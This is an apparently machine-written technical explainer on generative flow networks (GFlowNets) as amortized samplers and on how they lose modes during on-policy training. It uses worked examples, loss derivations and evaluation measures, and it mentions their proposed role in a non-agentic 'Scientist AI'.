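# GFlowNets as amortized samplers on target distributions with many separated modes

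## What a GFlowNet is and why a non-agentic AI would use one

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds objects one piece at a time, with a random choice at each step, so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to a given score. The objects can be molecules made of fragments, graphs made of arrows or sentences made of words. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with drug discovery in mind. A chemist who can test only a limited batch of molecules wants a varied one, because the score is a rough proxy for what a molecule does in the body. But a program that searches for the highest score tends to return near-copies of one molecule. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) lists other uses, including causal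 structure learning (working out which variables cause which), fine-tuning language models and reconstructing evolutionary trees.

A GFlowNet is an amortized sampler, which means the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each sample afterwards takes only a short, fixed procedure. In theory, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples exactly from its target distribution. In practice training is imperfect, and when the high-scoring objects fall into many separate groups, the network may produce objects from some groups and almost never from others.

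### Sampling when only a score is available

Write X for the set of all possible objects and R(x) for the score of object x, which the GFlowNet literature calls the reward. The task is to draw objects with probability

```
p(x) = R(x) / Z,    where Z = the sum of R(x) over all x in X
```

Scoring one object usually takes little compute, but calculating the partition function Z requires summing the rewards of all possible objects. The molecule experiments in the 2021 paper had up to 10^16 states, so computing that sum to draw one molecule is impractical.

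The main case is Bayesian inference, where the objects are hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, which is how plausible it was before the data came in, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Its posterior probability is proportional to the product of the two, so the product can serve as R(x), and Z is then the overall probability of the data. A GFlowNet with this reward learns to sample from the posterior, as Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) describe in their tutorial.

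Sampling hypotheses, instead of reporting only the best one, shows where equally plausible hypotheses differ. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu et al., 2023) gives a minimal example with two correlated variables, A and B. "A causes B" and "B causes A" generally fit passive observations equally well, but they imply different effects of intervening on A. A method that returns a single model has to choose between them arbitrarily, while a sampler with equal priors returns each half the time.

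*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer alternative to AI agents called the Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities but pursue no goals. One part would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and another would average the theories' predictions. GFlowNet training is one way to build the first part. If two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it 1%, the average is 45.5%. A sampler that has stopped generating the first theory would yield 1%, and a safety check based on that figure would allow the action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps a learned amortized sampler in the revised design to propose statements relevant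 to a question.

A mode is a region of high reward separated from other such regions by low-reward objects. Posteriors over theories are likely to have many modes, because theories that explain the same data in different ways tend to lie far apart, since a half-and-half hybrid of two good theories is usually bad.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo, and what amortization changes

Most of what follows uses a small target distribution over the eight three-bit strings. Let R(000) = R(111) = 10, and let R = 0.1 for the other six strings. The target has two modes, and Z = 10 + 10 + 6 × 0.1 = 20.6.

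The standard way to sample from such a target is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts from some object x and proposes a small random change that leads to a neighbour y. The common Metropolis–Hastings version, with symmetric proposals, accepts the move with probability R(y)/R(x), or with certainty if R(y) is larger. Z cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't need to be known. In the long run, the chain spends time on each object in proportion to its reward. But suppose each proposal flips one random bit and the chain starts at 000. Every flip from there leads to a string with reward 0.1, so the chain accepts only one proposal in a hundred. After leaving, it returns to 000 before reaching 111 in 60% of cases. Getting from one mode to the other takes about 258 steps on average, even though the target has only eight objects. If the reward of the six bad strings is lowered to 0.001, the average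 rises to about 25,000 steps.

Moving between separated modes gets harder for MCMC as the number of dimensions grows. Jain and colleagues write that when the modes fill a tiny share of the space and lie far apart, MCMC can take exponentially longer to sample all of them properly, or even to move from one to another. They add that improved MCMC methods for high-dimensional problems work for certain classes of distribution but do not carry over to objects like graphs and sequences.

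A GFlowNet builds every sample from the empty object, regardless of where the last one ended, so it doesn't have to cross the gap between modes at sampling time. Both 000 and 111 are three choices away from the empty object. A GFlowNet may also get more use out of each score. An MCMC run scores many objects but uses each score only for the next accept-or-reject decision, while a network trained on those scores can learn regularities in them. Jain and colleagues argue that if the target has such regularities, the network may assign probability to good regions that training never visited.

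A disadvantage of using a GFlowNet instead of a Markov chain is that drawing more samples will not recover a mode it missed in training. A stuck chain will eventually reach other modes if it can run long enough, but a GFlowNet that has not learned to produce 111 will need further training to do so.

### States, policies and flows

The construction process forms a graph. Its nodes, called states, are partial or finished objects, and each arrow is one construction step. The single initial state, s_0, is the empty object, and the finished objects are the states with no outgoing arrows. Since every step adds something, the arrows never form a loop. For the three-bit strings built from left to right, the empty string leads to 0 and 1, these lead to 00, 01, 10 and 11, and those lead to the eight finished strings.

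A GFlowNet assigns two sets of probabilities to the steps in this graph. The forward policy P_F(t|s) is the probability that the next step from state s leads to state t. To draw a sample, the GFlowNet follows this policy from s_0 to the end. The backward policy P_B(s|t) is the probability that the last step came from s, given that construction has reached t.

The flow connects these to the reward. Bengio and colleagues picture it as water in a network of pipes. An amount Z enters at s_0, divides at each state, and leaves through the finished objects, with R(x) coming out at x. The flow F(s) is the amount that passes through state s, and F(s→t) is the amount in the pipe from s to t. If the forward policy divides probability in the same proportions as the water, so that P_F(t|s) = F(s→t)/F(s), it produces each finished object x with probability proportional to R(x).

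When the graph is a tree, meaning that each state can arise in only one way, F(s) has a simple reading: it is the summed reward of all the ways to complete s. The three-bit example is a tree. Of the completions of 0, one has reward 10 and three have reward 0.1, so F(0) = 10.3. By symmetry F(1) = 10.3 as well. The completions of 00 are 000 and 001, so F(00) = 10.1. Here is the whole policy:

| State so far | Flow | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
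| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 20.6 | 10.3 / 20.6 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 10.3 | 10.1 / 10.3 ≈ 0.981 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 0.2 / 10.3 ≈ 0.019 |
| 00 | 10.1 | 10 / 10.1 ≈ 0.990 |
| 01 | 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 |
| 11 | 10.1 | 0.1 / 10.1 ≈ 0.010 |

The probability of 000 is the product of the probabilities of its three choices, (10.3/20.6) × (10.1/10.3) × (10/10.1). The intermediate flows cancel and leave 10/20.6, about 0.485. The string 111 has the same probability, and each of the other six strings has probability 0.1/20.6, about 0.005.

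We can fill in this table by hand because there are only eight strings. For 120-bit strings, F(0) would be a sum over 2^119 completions, so the network has to estimate it from the comparatively few strings scored during training.

Many graphs are not trees, because the same object can be built in several ways. If an object is a set of fragments that can be added in any order, there are six ways to build {a, b, c} but only one way to build {a}. A method that treats the graph as a tree counts each way as a separate object, and Bengio and colleagues proved in the 2021 paper that it then samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of ways to build x. For molecules, n(x) can grow exponentially with size, so such a method would heavily oversample large molecules. The backward policy P_B corrects this by dividing the reward of x among the paths that lead to it. There are generally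 many valid ways to divide the reward, and each fixed choice of P_B has exactly one matching P_F. In a tree, only one path leads to each object, so P_B = 1 everywhere.

### The four balance conditions

The network cannot compute flows by adding up rewards, so training takes a detour. One writes down an equation that correct flows must satisfy, measures how badly the network's current outputs violate it, and adjusts the weights to shrink the violation. Four such equations are in common use:

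```
Flow matching, for every unfinished state t other than s_0:
    sum of F(s→t) over all parents s  =  sum of F(t→u) over all children u

Detailed balance, for every step s→t:
    F(s) · P_F(t|s)  =  F(t) · P_B(s|t)

Trajectory balance, for every complete path s_0→s_1→ … →s_n = x:
    Z · P_F(s_1|s_0) · … · P_F(s_n|s_{n-1})
        =  R(x) · P_B(s_0|s_1) · … · P_B(s_{n-1}|s_n)

Subtrajectory balance, for every stretch s_m→ … →s_n of a path:
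    F(s_m) · P_F(s_{m+1}|s_m) · … · P_F(s_n|s_{n-1})
        =  F(s_n) · P_B(s_m|s_{m+1}) · … · P_B(s_{n-1}|s_n)
```

All of these training conditions require the flow into a finished object x to equal R(x). Flow matching, the condition in the 2021 paper, also requires the flow into each intermediate state to equal the flow out of it. Subtrajectory balance is the same as detailed balance when applied to a single step, and the same as trajectory balance when applied to the whole path.

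*Trajectory balance* (2022) proves that if trajectory balance holds on every complete path, the forward policy samples objects in proportion to R(x). To see why, fix a finished object x and add up the equation over all paths that end in x. On the left, the products of forward probabilities add up to p(x), the total probability of producing x, so the left side becomes Z · p(x). On the right, each product of backward probabilities is the chance that a random walk backwards from x takes that path. The graph has no loops and only s_0 lacks parents, so every backward walk ends at s_0 and these chances add up to 1. The right side is therefore R(x), which gives Z · p(x) = R(x). Summing over all x shows that Z equals the sum of all rewards, because the probabilities p(x) add up to 1. The equations therefore determine the partition function, and it doesn't have to be supplied in advance.

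The path to 010 in the example satisfies this equation. The left side is 20.6 × 0.5 × (0.2/10.3) × 0.5 = 0.1, and the right side is the reward, 0.1.

To train on the condition, take the logarithm of the left side divided by the right side and square it:

```
L(path) = ( log [ Z · (product of the P_F) / ( R(x) · (product of the P_B) ) ] )²
```

This loss is zero exactly when the equation holds. Suppose an untrained network picks every bit with a fair coin, so that each string has probability 1/8, and assume for simplicity that Z is already correct. On the path to 000, the ratio is 20.6/8 divided by 10, or 0.26, and the loss is 1.84. Because the ratio is below 1, the gradient raises the probability of that path. On the path to 010, the ratio is 25.75 and the loss is 10.55, so the gradient lowers the probability. In a real run, Z also starts out wrong. Whitammer and colleagues train log Z along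 with the other parameters and found that giving it a higher learning rate helps.

Each training iteration draws a path, scores the finished object, computes the loss and takes a gradient step. The equation has to hold on every path, so in principle the paths can come from any source that gives each one some chance of being drawn, not only from the current forward policy. Training on the network's own paths is called on-policy, and training on paths from elsewhere is called off-policy. In the molecule experiments of 2021, training was only slightly off-policy. At each step of a path, it followed the network's own choice with probability 0.95 and took a uniformly random step with probability 0.05.

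Each of the four conditions is enough to guarantee a correct sampler, but they differ in how quickly and steadily training reaches one. Flow matching and detailed balance compare only neighbouring states, so when the network discovers a surprisingly good object at the end of a long path, the correction reaches the first steps one state at a time. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) compares this with a well-known slowness in reinforcement learning. Trajectory balance corrects all the steps of a path at once, but it is noisy because the correction to an early choice depends on every random choice after it. *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2023) uses subtrajectory balance as a compromise. This loss includes every stretch of a path (a path of three steps has six) and weights a stretch of length k by λ^k. It approaches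 detailed balance when λ is near zero and trajectory balance when λ is very large. In the paper's experiments, values in between lowered the variance of the gradient and sped up convergence, including on targets with long paths and sparse rewards, where the older losses did poorly.

The choice of loss affects what the sampler produces. Whitammer and colleagues trained samplers to generate peptides, which are short protein sequences, using a classifier's estimate of antimicrobial activity as the reward. They kept the 100 best of 2,048 peptides from each method. Trajectory balance reached a mean reward of 0.85 and an average edit distance between peptides, a measure of variety, of 18.35. Flow matching reached 0.78 and 12.61. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method, had a higher reward than flow matching, at 0.80, but a distance of only 8.36.

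That last figure reflects a difference in aims. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, so on the three-bit target a policy that always writes 000 is optimal, despite the existence of 111. For a GFlowNet the same policy is badly wrong, since half the probability belongs elsewhere. Mathematically, though, the two approaches are closer than this suggests. Whitammer and colleagues point out that on a tree, GFlowNet training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a suitable bonus for randomness. The two differ when many paths lead to the same object.

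### HyperGrid and rugged targets

Anyone can list the modes of the three-bit target. For a harder test with a known answer, Bengio and colleagues built an environment in the 2021 paper that later work calls HyperGrid, and GFlowNet researchers have used it ever since. The objects are the cells of a grid with n dimensions and H cells along each side. Construction starts in the corner where all coordinates are zero. Each step either raises one coordinate by 1 or stops, and the cell where it stops is the finished object. In the slightly tidied version by Whitammer and colleagues, the reward is

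```
R(x) = R0
     + 0.5  if |x_i/(H−1) − 0.5| lies in (0.25, 0.5] for every coordinate i
     + 2    if |x_i/(H−1) − 0.5| lies in (0.3, 0.4)  for every coordinate i
```

The first condition holds on a plateau in each corner of the grid, and the second holds at a small peak on each plateau. Everywhere else is a trough with the tiny reward R0. A grid with n dimensions has 2^n corners and so 2^n modes.

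The usual test has n = 4 and H = 8, which gives 4,096 cells. A cell is a peak if every coordinate is 1 or 6, so there are 16 peaks, each with reward 2.5 + R0. Another 240 cells form the plateaus, with reward 0.5 + R0, and the remaining 3,840 form the trough. The share of cells that are peaks falls quickly as n grows, from one in 256 at n = 4 to about one in a million at n = 10, where there would be 1,024 separate peaks to find.

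A target is rugged when it has many modes and following local improvements does not lead from one mode to another, or from a random starting point to any of them. Every step from a peak goes down. In the middle of a trough, all the neighbours have the same reward R0, so comparing them does not show where a peak might be. Researchers set the difficulty through R0. At R0 = 0.1, a Metropolis–Hastings chain on a plateau accepts a proposed step into the trough one time in six. At R0 = 0.001, it accepts about one in 500 and must then wander across four trough cells to reach the next plateau.

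A GFlowNet's path to the far corner runs through the same trough cells. The flow F(s) through a trough cell can be large even though the cell's reward is tiny, because the flow includes all the reward that lies further on. A well-trained policy therefore continues through the trough despite its low reward.

The 2021 paper's experiments fit this account. They tested R0 at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with ten runs per setting. As R0 fell, the chain took much longer to visit every mode, while the GFlowNet was only slightly affected. The chain also needed exponentially more samples than the GFlowNet to come equally close to the target. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, found all the modes too, but more slowly than the GFlowNet and only with a bonus for randomness far above the usual setting. The true list of modes is unknown for the molecules, so the measure there was the number of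 distinct molecular scaffolds with a reward above 8. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500, and an MCMC method called MARS found fewer than 100.

The grid is small and very regular, which limits what one can conclude from it. Whitammer and colleagues measured the error on it from the last 200,000 states visited in training, about 49 visits per cell, so a training run can visit every cell. The peaks are at every combination of the same two coordinate values, so a network that has found a few corners has a fair chance of extrapolating to the others. Whitammer and colleagues present the grid as a test of that ability. A posterior over scientific theories is too large to search exhaustively, and its modes may not be arranged so regularly.

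In *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, the abstract of a 2023 talk, Bengio claims that GFlowNets do not suffer from the problem of mixing between modes, but need exploratory training to discover them. This moves the difficulty from sampling to training, where it is not obviously smaller. In October 2026, five years after the method appeared, da Silva and colleagues reported that GFlowNets often fail to reproduce even simple distributions with several modes over fairly small sets of objects.

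## How modes are lost during training

Trajectory balance guarantees a correct sampler only if its equation holds on every complete path, but training checks the equation only on the paths it draws. A 120-bit target has about 10^36 paths, so a run that draws a hundred million leaves nearly all of them unchecked. The sampler's accuracy on the unchecked paths depends on how well the network generalizes from the drawn ones. If training never draws a path that leads to a particular mode, the training loss contains no information about that mode.

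The large number of paths is one part of the problem. Another is that in on-policy training the sampler generates its own training data, so once a mode has become unlikely, the correction that would make it likely again almost vanishes.

### What on-policy training minimizes

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

```
KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all outcomes of  q · log(q / p)
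```

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a sampler q and a target p is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p can change its value, so KL(q ‖ p) is called the reverse divergence and KL(p ‖ q) the forward divergence.

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, proved that on-policy trajectory balance follows the gradient of the reverse divergence. The two distributions here are over whole paths. One is the distribution of paths that the forward policy draws. The other comes from picking a finished object from the true target and walking back to the start with the backward policy. The proof is short. The gradient of the loss on one path, with respect to the forward policy's parameters, is

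```
2 · log[ Z · P_F(path) / (R(x) · P_B(path | x)) ] · gradient of log P_F(path)
```

The logarithm equals log(q/p) for that path plus a constant that depends only on how far the learned Z is from the true one. The gradient of log P_F averages to zero over the policy's own paths, so the constant drops out and the expected gradient is exactly twice that of KL(q ‖ p). An error in Z therefore makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their expected direction. This result holds only for the forward policy, since a backward policy trained at the same time has a different expected gradient.

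The reverse divergence weights every outcome by the sampler's own probability q. Where q is close to zero, the term q · log(q/p) is also close to zero, however much probability the target puts there. A sampler that drops half the target and reproduces the rest perfectly has a reverse divergence of log 2, about 0.69. If it drops only a mode that holds 10% of the target, the divergence is about 0.11. The forward divergence weights by p instead, so it grows without limit as the sampler's probability for a mode goes to zero.

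On the three-bit target, a policy that has almost entirely lost the good string 111 scores much better than an untrained policy by reverse divergence, but much worse by forward divergence. The untrained policy picks every bit with a fair coin. It produces both good strings, 000 and 111, but three quarters of its samples are among the six bad strings. Its reverse divergence is 2.10 and its forward divergence is 1.22. A policy that starts with 1 only once in a million samples, and is otherwise exact, has a reverse divergence of 0.69 and a forward divergence of 6.21.

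The exact target is still the only distribution with a reverse divergence of zero, so minimizing that divergence does not favor a sampler that misses a mode over a correct one. Whitammer and colleagues found that on-policy trajectory balance can do better than expected from its link to the reverse divergence. On a 128 × 128 grid with four modes, it found all four and fitted them well, while methods that trained the policy on the forward divergence found the modes sooner but fitted them imprecisely. The backward policy was learned in that test, so trajectory balance was not fully equivalent to minimizing the reverse divergence.

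### A low loss with half the target missing

Suppose only the first row of the policy table for the three-bit strings changes, so that the first bit is 1 with probability d instead of 0.5. The ratio inside the logarithm is then Z · (1 − d)/10.3 for every path through 0 and Z · d/10.3 for every path through 1. Suppose also that Z has already been trained to the value that best fits this policy's own paths. The last column below shows the size of the expected gradient on the log-odds of choosing 1, which is 2 · d · (1 − d) · log((1 − d)/d).

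| d | Learned Z | Loss on a path through 1 | Average on-policy loss | Expected gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 10.4 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| 0.000001 | 10.3 | 191 | 0.0002 | 0.000028 |

From the second row down, the average loss falls even though the sampler gets worse. At d = 0.000001, Z has settled near 10.3, the summed reward of the strings that begin with 0, and the equation holds almost exactly on the paths that the policy usually draws. The loss on each path through 1 is about 191, but those paths have a weight of only one millionth in the average, so the reported loss is about 0.0002 even though half the target is missing. The expected gradient that would restore the lost branch is about 14,000 times weaker than at d = 0.1.

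That gradient is weak because the policy rarely draws strings that begin with 1. If it draws 111, the update from that one path is very large. But over 100,000 further paths, the policy has only about a 10% chance of drawing any string that begins with 1.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved a bound that shows what a low loss is worth. In the notation used here, it reads

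```
KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q)  ≤  c · √( C · average training loss )
```

where q and p are now distributions over finished objects. For trajectory balance, c is at most 2. C is the coverage ratio. To compute it, take each path's share of the total mismatch between the forward and backward path distributions, divide by the path's share of the training data, and keep the largest result. If training never draws a path on which the two disagree, C is infinite and the bound gives no information.

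In the last row of the table, c is about 1. Half of the mismatch lies on paths through 1, which supply one millionth of the training data, so C is 500,000. The bound is 9.8, and the true value is 6.9. If C had been 1, the same loss would have guaranteed a value below 0.014. These two situations can't be told apart from the loss alone. Hu and colleagues also prove that training converges to the target at a known rate if the network can represent the solution, but they assume that C stays below a fixed limit throughout training. They list coverage among the conditions that still need to be checked in practice.

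The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much damage surplus flow on a single step can do. In a regular tree with equal rewards, it can do more damage near the root than near the finished objects. On the three-bit target, a wrong first choice can lose half the probability, while a wrong choice after 01 affects two strings that together hold 1%.

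### How a sampler reaches that state

If the three-bit policy started from a fair coin and followed exact expected gradients, it would not collapse. A mode can be lost when the policy has found another mode but has seen only low-reward strings from the region that contains the missing one. Suppose a run has drawn all four strings that begin with 0, including 000, but only 100, 101 and 110 from the other branch. The rewards seen so far total 10.3 for strings that begin with 0 and 0.3 for strings that begin with 1, so a policy that fits them begins with 1 in 2.8% of samples. That probability is correct for the incomplete data, but it makes the missing string, 111, harder to draw. With only eight strings, the error is soon corrected as the run continues. But if the high-reward string were one of 2^119 that begin with 1, the rewards seen from that branch could stay low for the whole run.

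Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. They divide the paths into a set A that ends in easily reached modes and a set B that ends in the others. If Q is the behaviour distribution, the distribution that supplies the training paths, then

```
average loss = Q(A) · (average loss on A) + Q(B) · (average loss on B)
```

Training fits A first, so the first term shrinks towards zero and all the remaining signal is multiplied by Q(B). On-policy training makes Q(B) smaller still, because the policy shifts towards the modes it has already fitted. The same paper proves that if the on-policy loss reaches exactly zero, then under mild conditions Z times the probability of x equals R(x) for every object x the policy can produce, and equals zero for every other object. This loop can therefore end with zero loss even though the policy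 never samples whole regions of the target.

Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, show the problem in a minimal example, a chain of states s_0, s_1, …, s_N. At each state the policy either stops, which makes that state the finished object, or moves on to the next. The two end states have reward 101 and the rest have reward 1. With 100 states the rewards add up to 300, so the exact policy stops at s_0 with probability 101/300, about 0.34. The policy is a table with one adjustable number per state, which is enough to represent the exact solution.

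An untrained policy stops with probability one half at each state, so it reaches the far end with probability 0.5^N. For 100 states, N is 99, so the probability is about 10^−30. On-policy trajectory balance first reached the far end after about 190,000 paths and had still not converged after 200,000.

The untrained policy had a 10^−30 probability of reaching the far end, so it could not have done so in 190,000 attempts. The policy must have changed during training, probably by fitting the rewards of the middle states, which are all equal. Once it has visited a few of these states, fitting their rewards makes it continue more than half the time, so it gets a little further. But sampling the first mode correctly slows the search for the second. When the policy has visited only s_0 and the next five states, stopping in proportion to reward means stopping at s_0 in 101 of every 106 paths.

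### Why a larger batch hardly helps

A neural policy usually computes its choices with a softmax, which gives every permitted step a probability above zero, so no mode is ever impossible. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a reachable set, which contains the finished objects that the current policy produces within T steps with probability at least ε. An object drops out of the set when the probabilities of the steps on its path multiply to less than ε.

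If a policy samples objects outside a given set with total probability at most ε, it must draw at least 1/ε paths on average to reach one. This number grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way. A single step with probability 0.001 requires a thousand paths on average, and three such steps require a billion.

At d = 0.000001, the three-bit policy visits the lost branch once per million paths on average, or once in about 977 updates with batches of 1,024 paths. If 64 machines each contribute such a batch, a visit comes once in about 15 updates, but it still takes a million paths, and that one path is averaged with 65,535 others. The larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the expected gradient, but the expected gradient itself has nearly vanished.

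Younis and colleagues compared two ways of using 64 parallel learners on a genomic design task with 1,024 optima, keeping the total number of environment interactions the same. Learners that all shared one policy, which amounts to using a larger batch, found 20% of the optima. Separate policies, which may miss different optima, found 31% when trained without any communication.

Occasional random steps can fail for a similar reason. Suppose each step has two options and the sampler picks one uniformly at random 5% of the time, the rate used in the 2021 molecule experiments. Then each option has a probability of at least 0.025, which is enough for the three-bit target, where one choice separates the two modes. But a mode that takes ten unlikely choices to reach could still have a probability of about 10^−16. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, trained a GFlowNet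 with such random steps on a target shaped like two rings. The GFlowNet put most of its probability on one ring and too little on the more distant one.

### Errors with other causes

A GFlowNet can visit every part of its target and still sample badly, for example when its network cannot represent the right policy. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, which computes a description of each node from its neighbours and gives the same output for some different graphs. da Silva and colleagues used this limitation to construct targets in which the sampler can add one of two edges to a starting graph, leading to graphs with rewards 0.1 and 0.9. The network cannot distinguish the two actions, so it must give them equal probability, and in the experiments its error stayed constant throughout training.

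Here, unlike in a collapse, the problem shows up in the training loss. The policy visits both graphs constantly, and the average loss stays at about 1.2 even with the best possible Z. Hu and colleagues treat this kind of error separately from coverage. At each point in training, they split the imbalance into a part that a small change in the parameters could reduce and a residual that no small change could. The residual raises the loss but contributes nothing to the gradient. For a table with a free entry for every choice, like the one in the chain environment, the residual is zero, so limited capacity can't explain the chain's slow start.

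The two causes can occur together in real problems, but changing only the training paths helps to separate them. Whitammer and colleagues trained samplers on posteriors over causal graphs with up to five nodes, few enough to list every graph. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds log 2. With on-policy trajectory balance, the error rose from 0.022 for three nodes to 0.277 for five. Training with the same loss on more exploratory paths gave an error of 0.0005 for five nodes. A network that could not represent the posterior would have failed in both cases.

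Other errors spread probability too thinly. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, tested samplers on biochemical design tasks small enough to enumerate. The samples' average reward started far below the target's average and rose very slowly. In some cases it never reached the target's average, even after tens of thousands of training rounds, because the samplers were still producing too many low-reward objects. On the 2021 molecule task, earlier researchers had reported a slope of 0.58 between the logarithm of the sampling probability and the logarithm of the reward. An exact sampler would have a slope of 1. At 0.58, a molecule with ten times the reward is sampled only about four times as often.

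A GFlowNet starts out underfitted in this way because an untrained policy is close to random. Practitioners often raise the reward to a power between 3 and 10 to encourage the discovery of the best objects, which moves the target further from the initial policy. Underfitting and collapse need opposite corrections, because an underfitted sampler covers the modes but gives them too little probability, while a collapsed one concentrates on too few of them.

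Shen and colleagues (2023) also identified a problem of credit assignment, or working out which steps deserve credit for a reward. For example, if strings grow by adding letters at either end, ABCD might have a high reward because it contains BC. When the sampler builds ABCD through A, AB and ABC, trajectory balance adjusts the choices along that path, which doesn't include the state BC. The policy may therefore learn little about BC and fail to extend it into other good strings. Shen and colleagues proposed a remedy, but when a sampler misses a mode, it still matters whether the run never drew a good example or drew several and credited the wrong steps.

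### Measuring what the sampler covers

The collapsed three-bit sampler is a test case for the usual measures because its errors are easy to compute. The table compares it with the exact sampler at d = 0.000001.

| Measure | Exact sampler | Collapsed sampler | What the measurement requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average on-policy loss | 0 | 0.0002 | Only the sampler and the reward |
| Average reward of samples | 9.71 | 9.71 | The target's average, for comparison |
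| Learned Z | 20.6 | 10.3 | The true Z, for comparison |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.5 | A list of all objects |
| Correlation of log probability with log reward | 1 | 0.28 | Test objects from both modes |
| Average log-likelihood of target samples | −0.86 | −7.07 | Samples from the target |
| Gap between upper and lower bounds on log Z | 0 | 6.9 | Samples from the target |

The first two measures do not detect the collapse. The average reward is the same with or without it because both halves of the target have the same average reward. The other measures detect the collapse, but each requires information that is hard to get on a real problem.

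When the space is small enough to list, one can compute the distance between the sampler and the target directly. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Some papers instead report an average over cells, which can make a severe failure look small. On a 32 × 32 grid with four modes, Malek and colleagues report a final distance of 0.00146 for on-policy trajectory balance. If that is the average absolute difference per cell, the sum over the 1,024 cells is about 1.5. A sampler that found only one of four equal modes would have the same sum.

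An error in the learned Z, the sampler's estimate of the target's total reward, can be a clear sign of lost modes. If the lost modes hold half the total reward, the learned Z is half its true value. But the true Z is usually unknown, and the learned value settles at the total reward of the modes the sampler has found, so a stable Z is not evidence of a correct one. The error can also be small, since losing a mode that holds 1% of the target lowers Z by only 1%.

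A more sensitive test is to draw samples from the true target and compute the probability that the sampler would produce each one. The collapsed sampler gives 111 a probability of about one in a million, which clearly lowers the average log-likelihood. When several paths lead to the same object, one can estimate the sampler's probability of producing it by drawing paths backwards from the object with P_B and averaging P_F/P_B over those paths.

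The same samples provide bounds on log Z from both sides, which follow from the definitions of the two divergences:

```
average over the sampler's paths of  log[ R(x) · P_B(path | x) / P_F(path) ]  =  log Z − reverse KL
average over the target's paths of   log[ R(x) · P_B(path | x) / P_F(path) ]  =  log Z + forward KL
```

Neither divergence can be negative, so the first average is a lower bound and the second is an upper bound. For the collapsed sampler, the lower bound corresponds to Z = 10.3 and the upper bound to Z = 10,300. The true value is 20.6, and the wide gap between the bounds shows that the sampler fits the target badly. The sampler's own samples give only the lower bound, which would not reveal the problem by itself.

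These tests depend on how well the samples represent the target. Suppose the samples come from a Markov chain that started at 000 and never crossed to 111. Then the second average also equals 10.3, the two supposed bounds agree, and the collapsed sampler passes. The correlation between log probability and log reward, which Whitammer and colleagues used to assess samplers of molecules, has a similar weakness. For the collapsed sampler, it is 0.28 over all eight strings but exactly 1 over the four that begin with 0. The correlation can also be high when the slope is wrong, as with the diluted samplers that Shen and colleagues studied.

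da Silva and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure that needs neither Z nor a full list. It takes small random sets of objects, rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each adds up to 1 within the set, and averages the total variation distance between them. On sequence and set generation tasks, its rank correlation with the true distance was 0.90 and 0.99, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute. A comparison of 000 with 111 would expose the collapse immediately, while a comparison of 000 with 010 would show nothing. In the authors' implementation, the sets come from batches that a fixed policy draws. If that policy never gets to a mode, the mode never enters a comparison.

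The most common measure in the literature is the number of distinct modes found during training. This count includes every mode that any training path has reached, even if the sampler later stops producing it. Over ten million training paths, a three-bit policy with d = 0.000001 would draw 111 about ten times, so the count would include both modes. A user who then drew 1,000 samples from this policy would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing 111.

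Da Silva and colleagues trained two GFlowNet variants without forcing the flow into each finished object to equal its reward, an omission they suspect affected some earlier published experiments. The variants found more high-reward objects during training than ordinary trajectory balance did. They also scored 100% on every task tested under an accuracy measure based on average reward, while trajectory balance scored between 81% and 97%. But only trajectory balance had learned to sample close to the target, so both measures favoured the wrong samplers. The researchers prove that, even with zero loss, the variants sample in proportion to the reward multiplied by an arbitrary learned factor.

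Younis and colleagues also count modes cumulatively, so their 20% and 31% include modes that were found during training but that the final policies may no longer produce. This may be the right count for drug discovery, where the product is the list of molecules found. But a sampler of hypotheses has to keep producing the ones it found, because a hypothesis it has lost gets no weight in an averaged estimate of risk.

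## Exploration and off-policy data for a single sampler

A sampler that has lost a mode rarely draws the paths that would correct it, so the natural remedy is to take some training paths from another source. The collapsed three-bit policy described earlier begins with 1 once in a million samples. If half of the training paths instead choose their first bit with a fair coin, a quarter of all training paths begin with 1. The average loss then rises from 0.0002 to about 48, and the expected gradient that would restore the lost branch becomes 250,000 times stronger.

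A coin flip is enough to generate paths to the missing modes on this target, but on a large target, finding a source of such paths is the hard part.

### Why balance losses accept paths from any source

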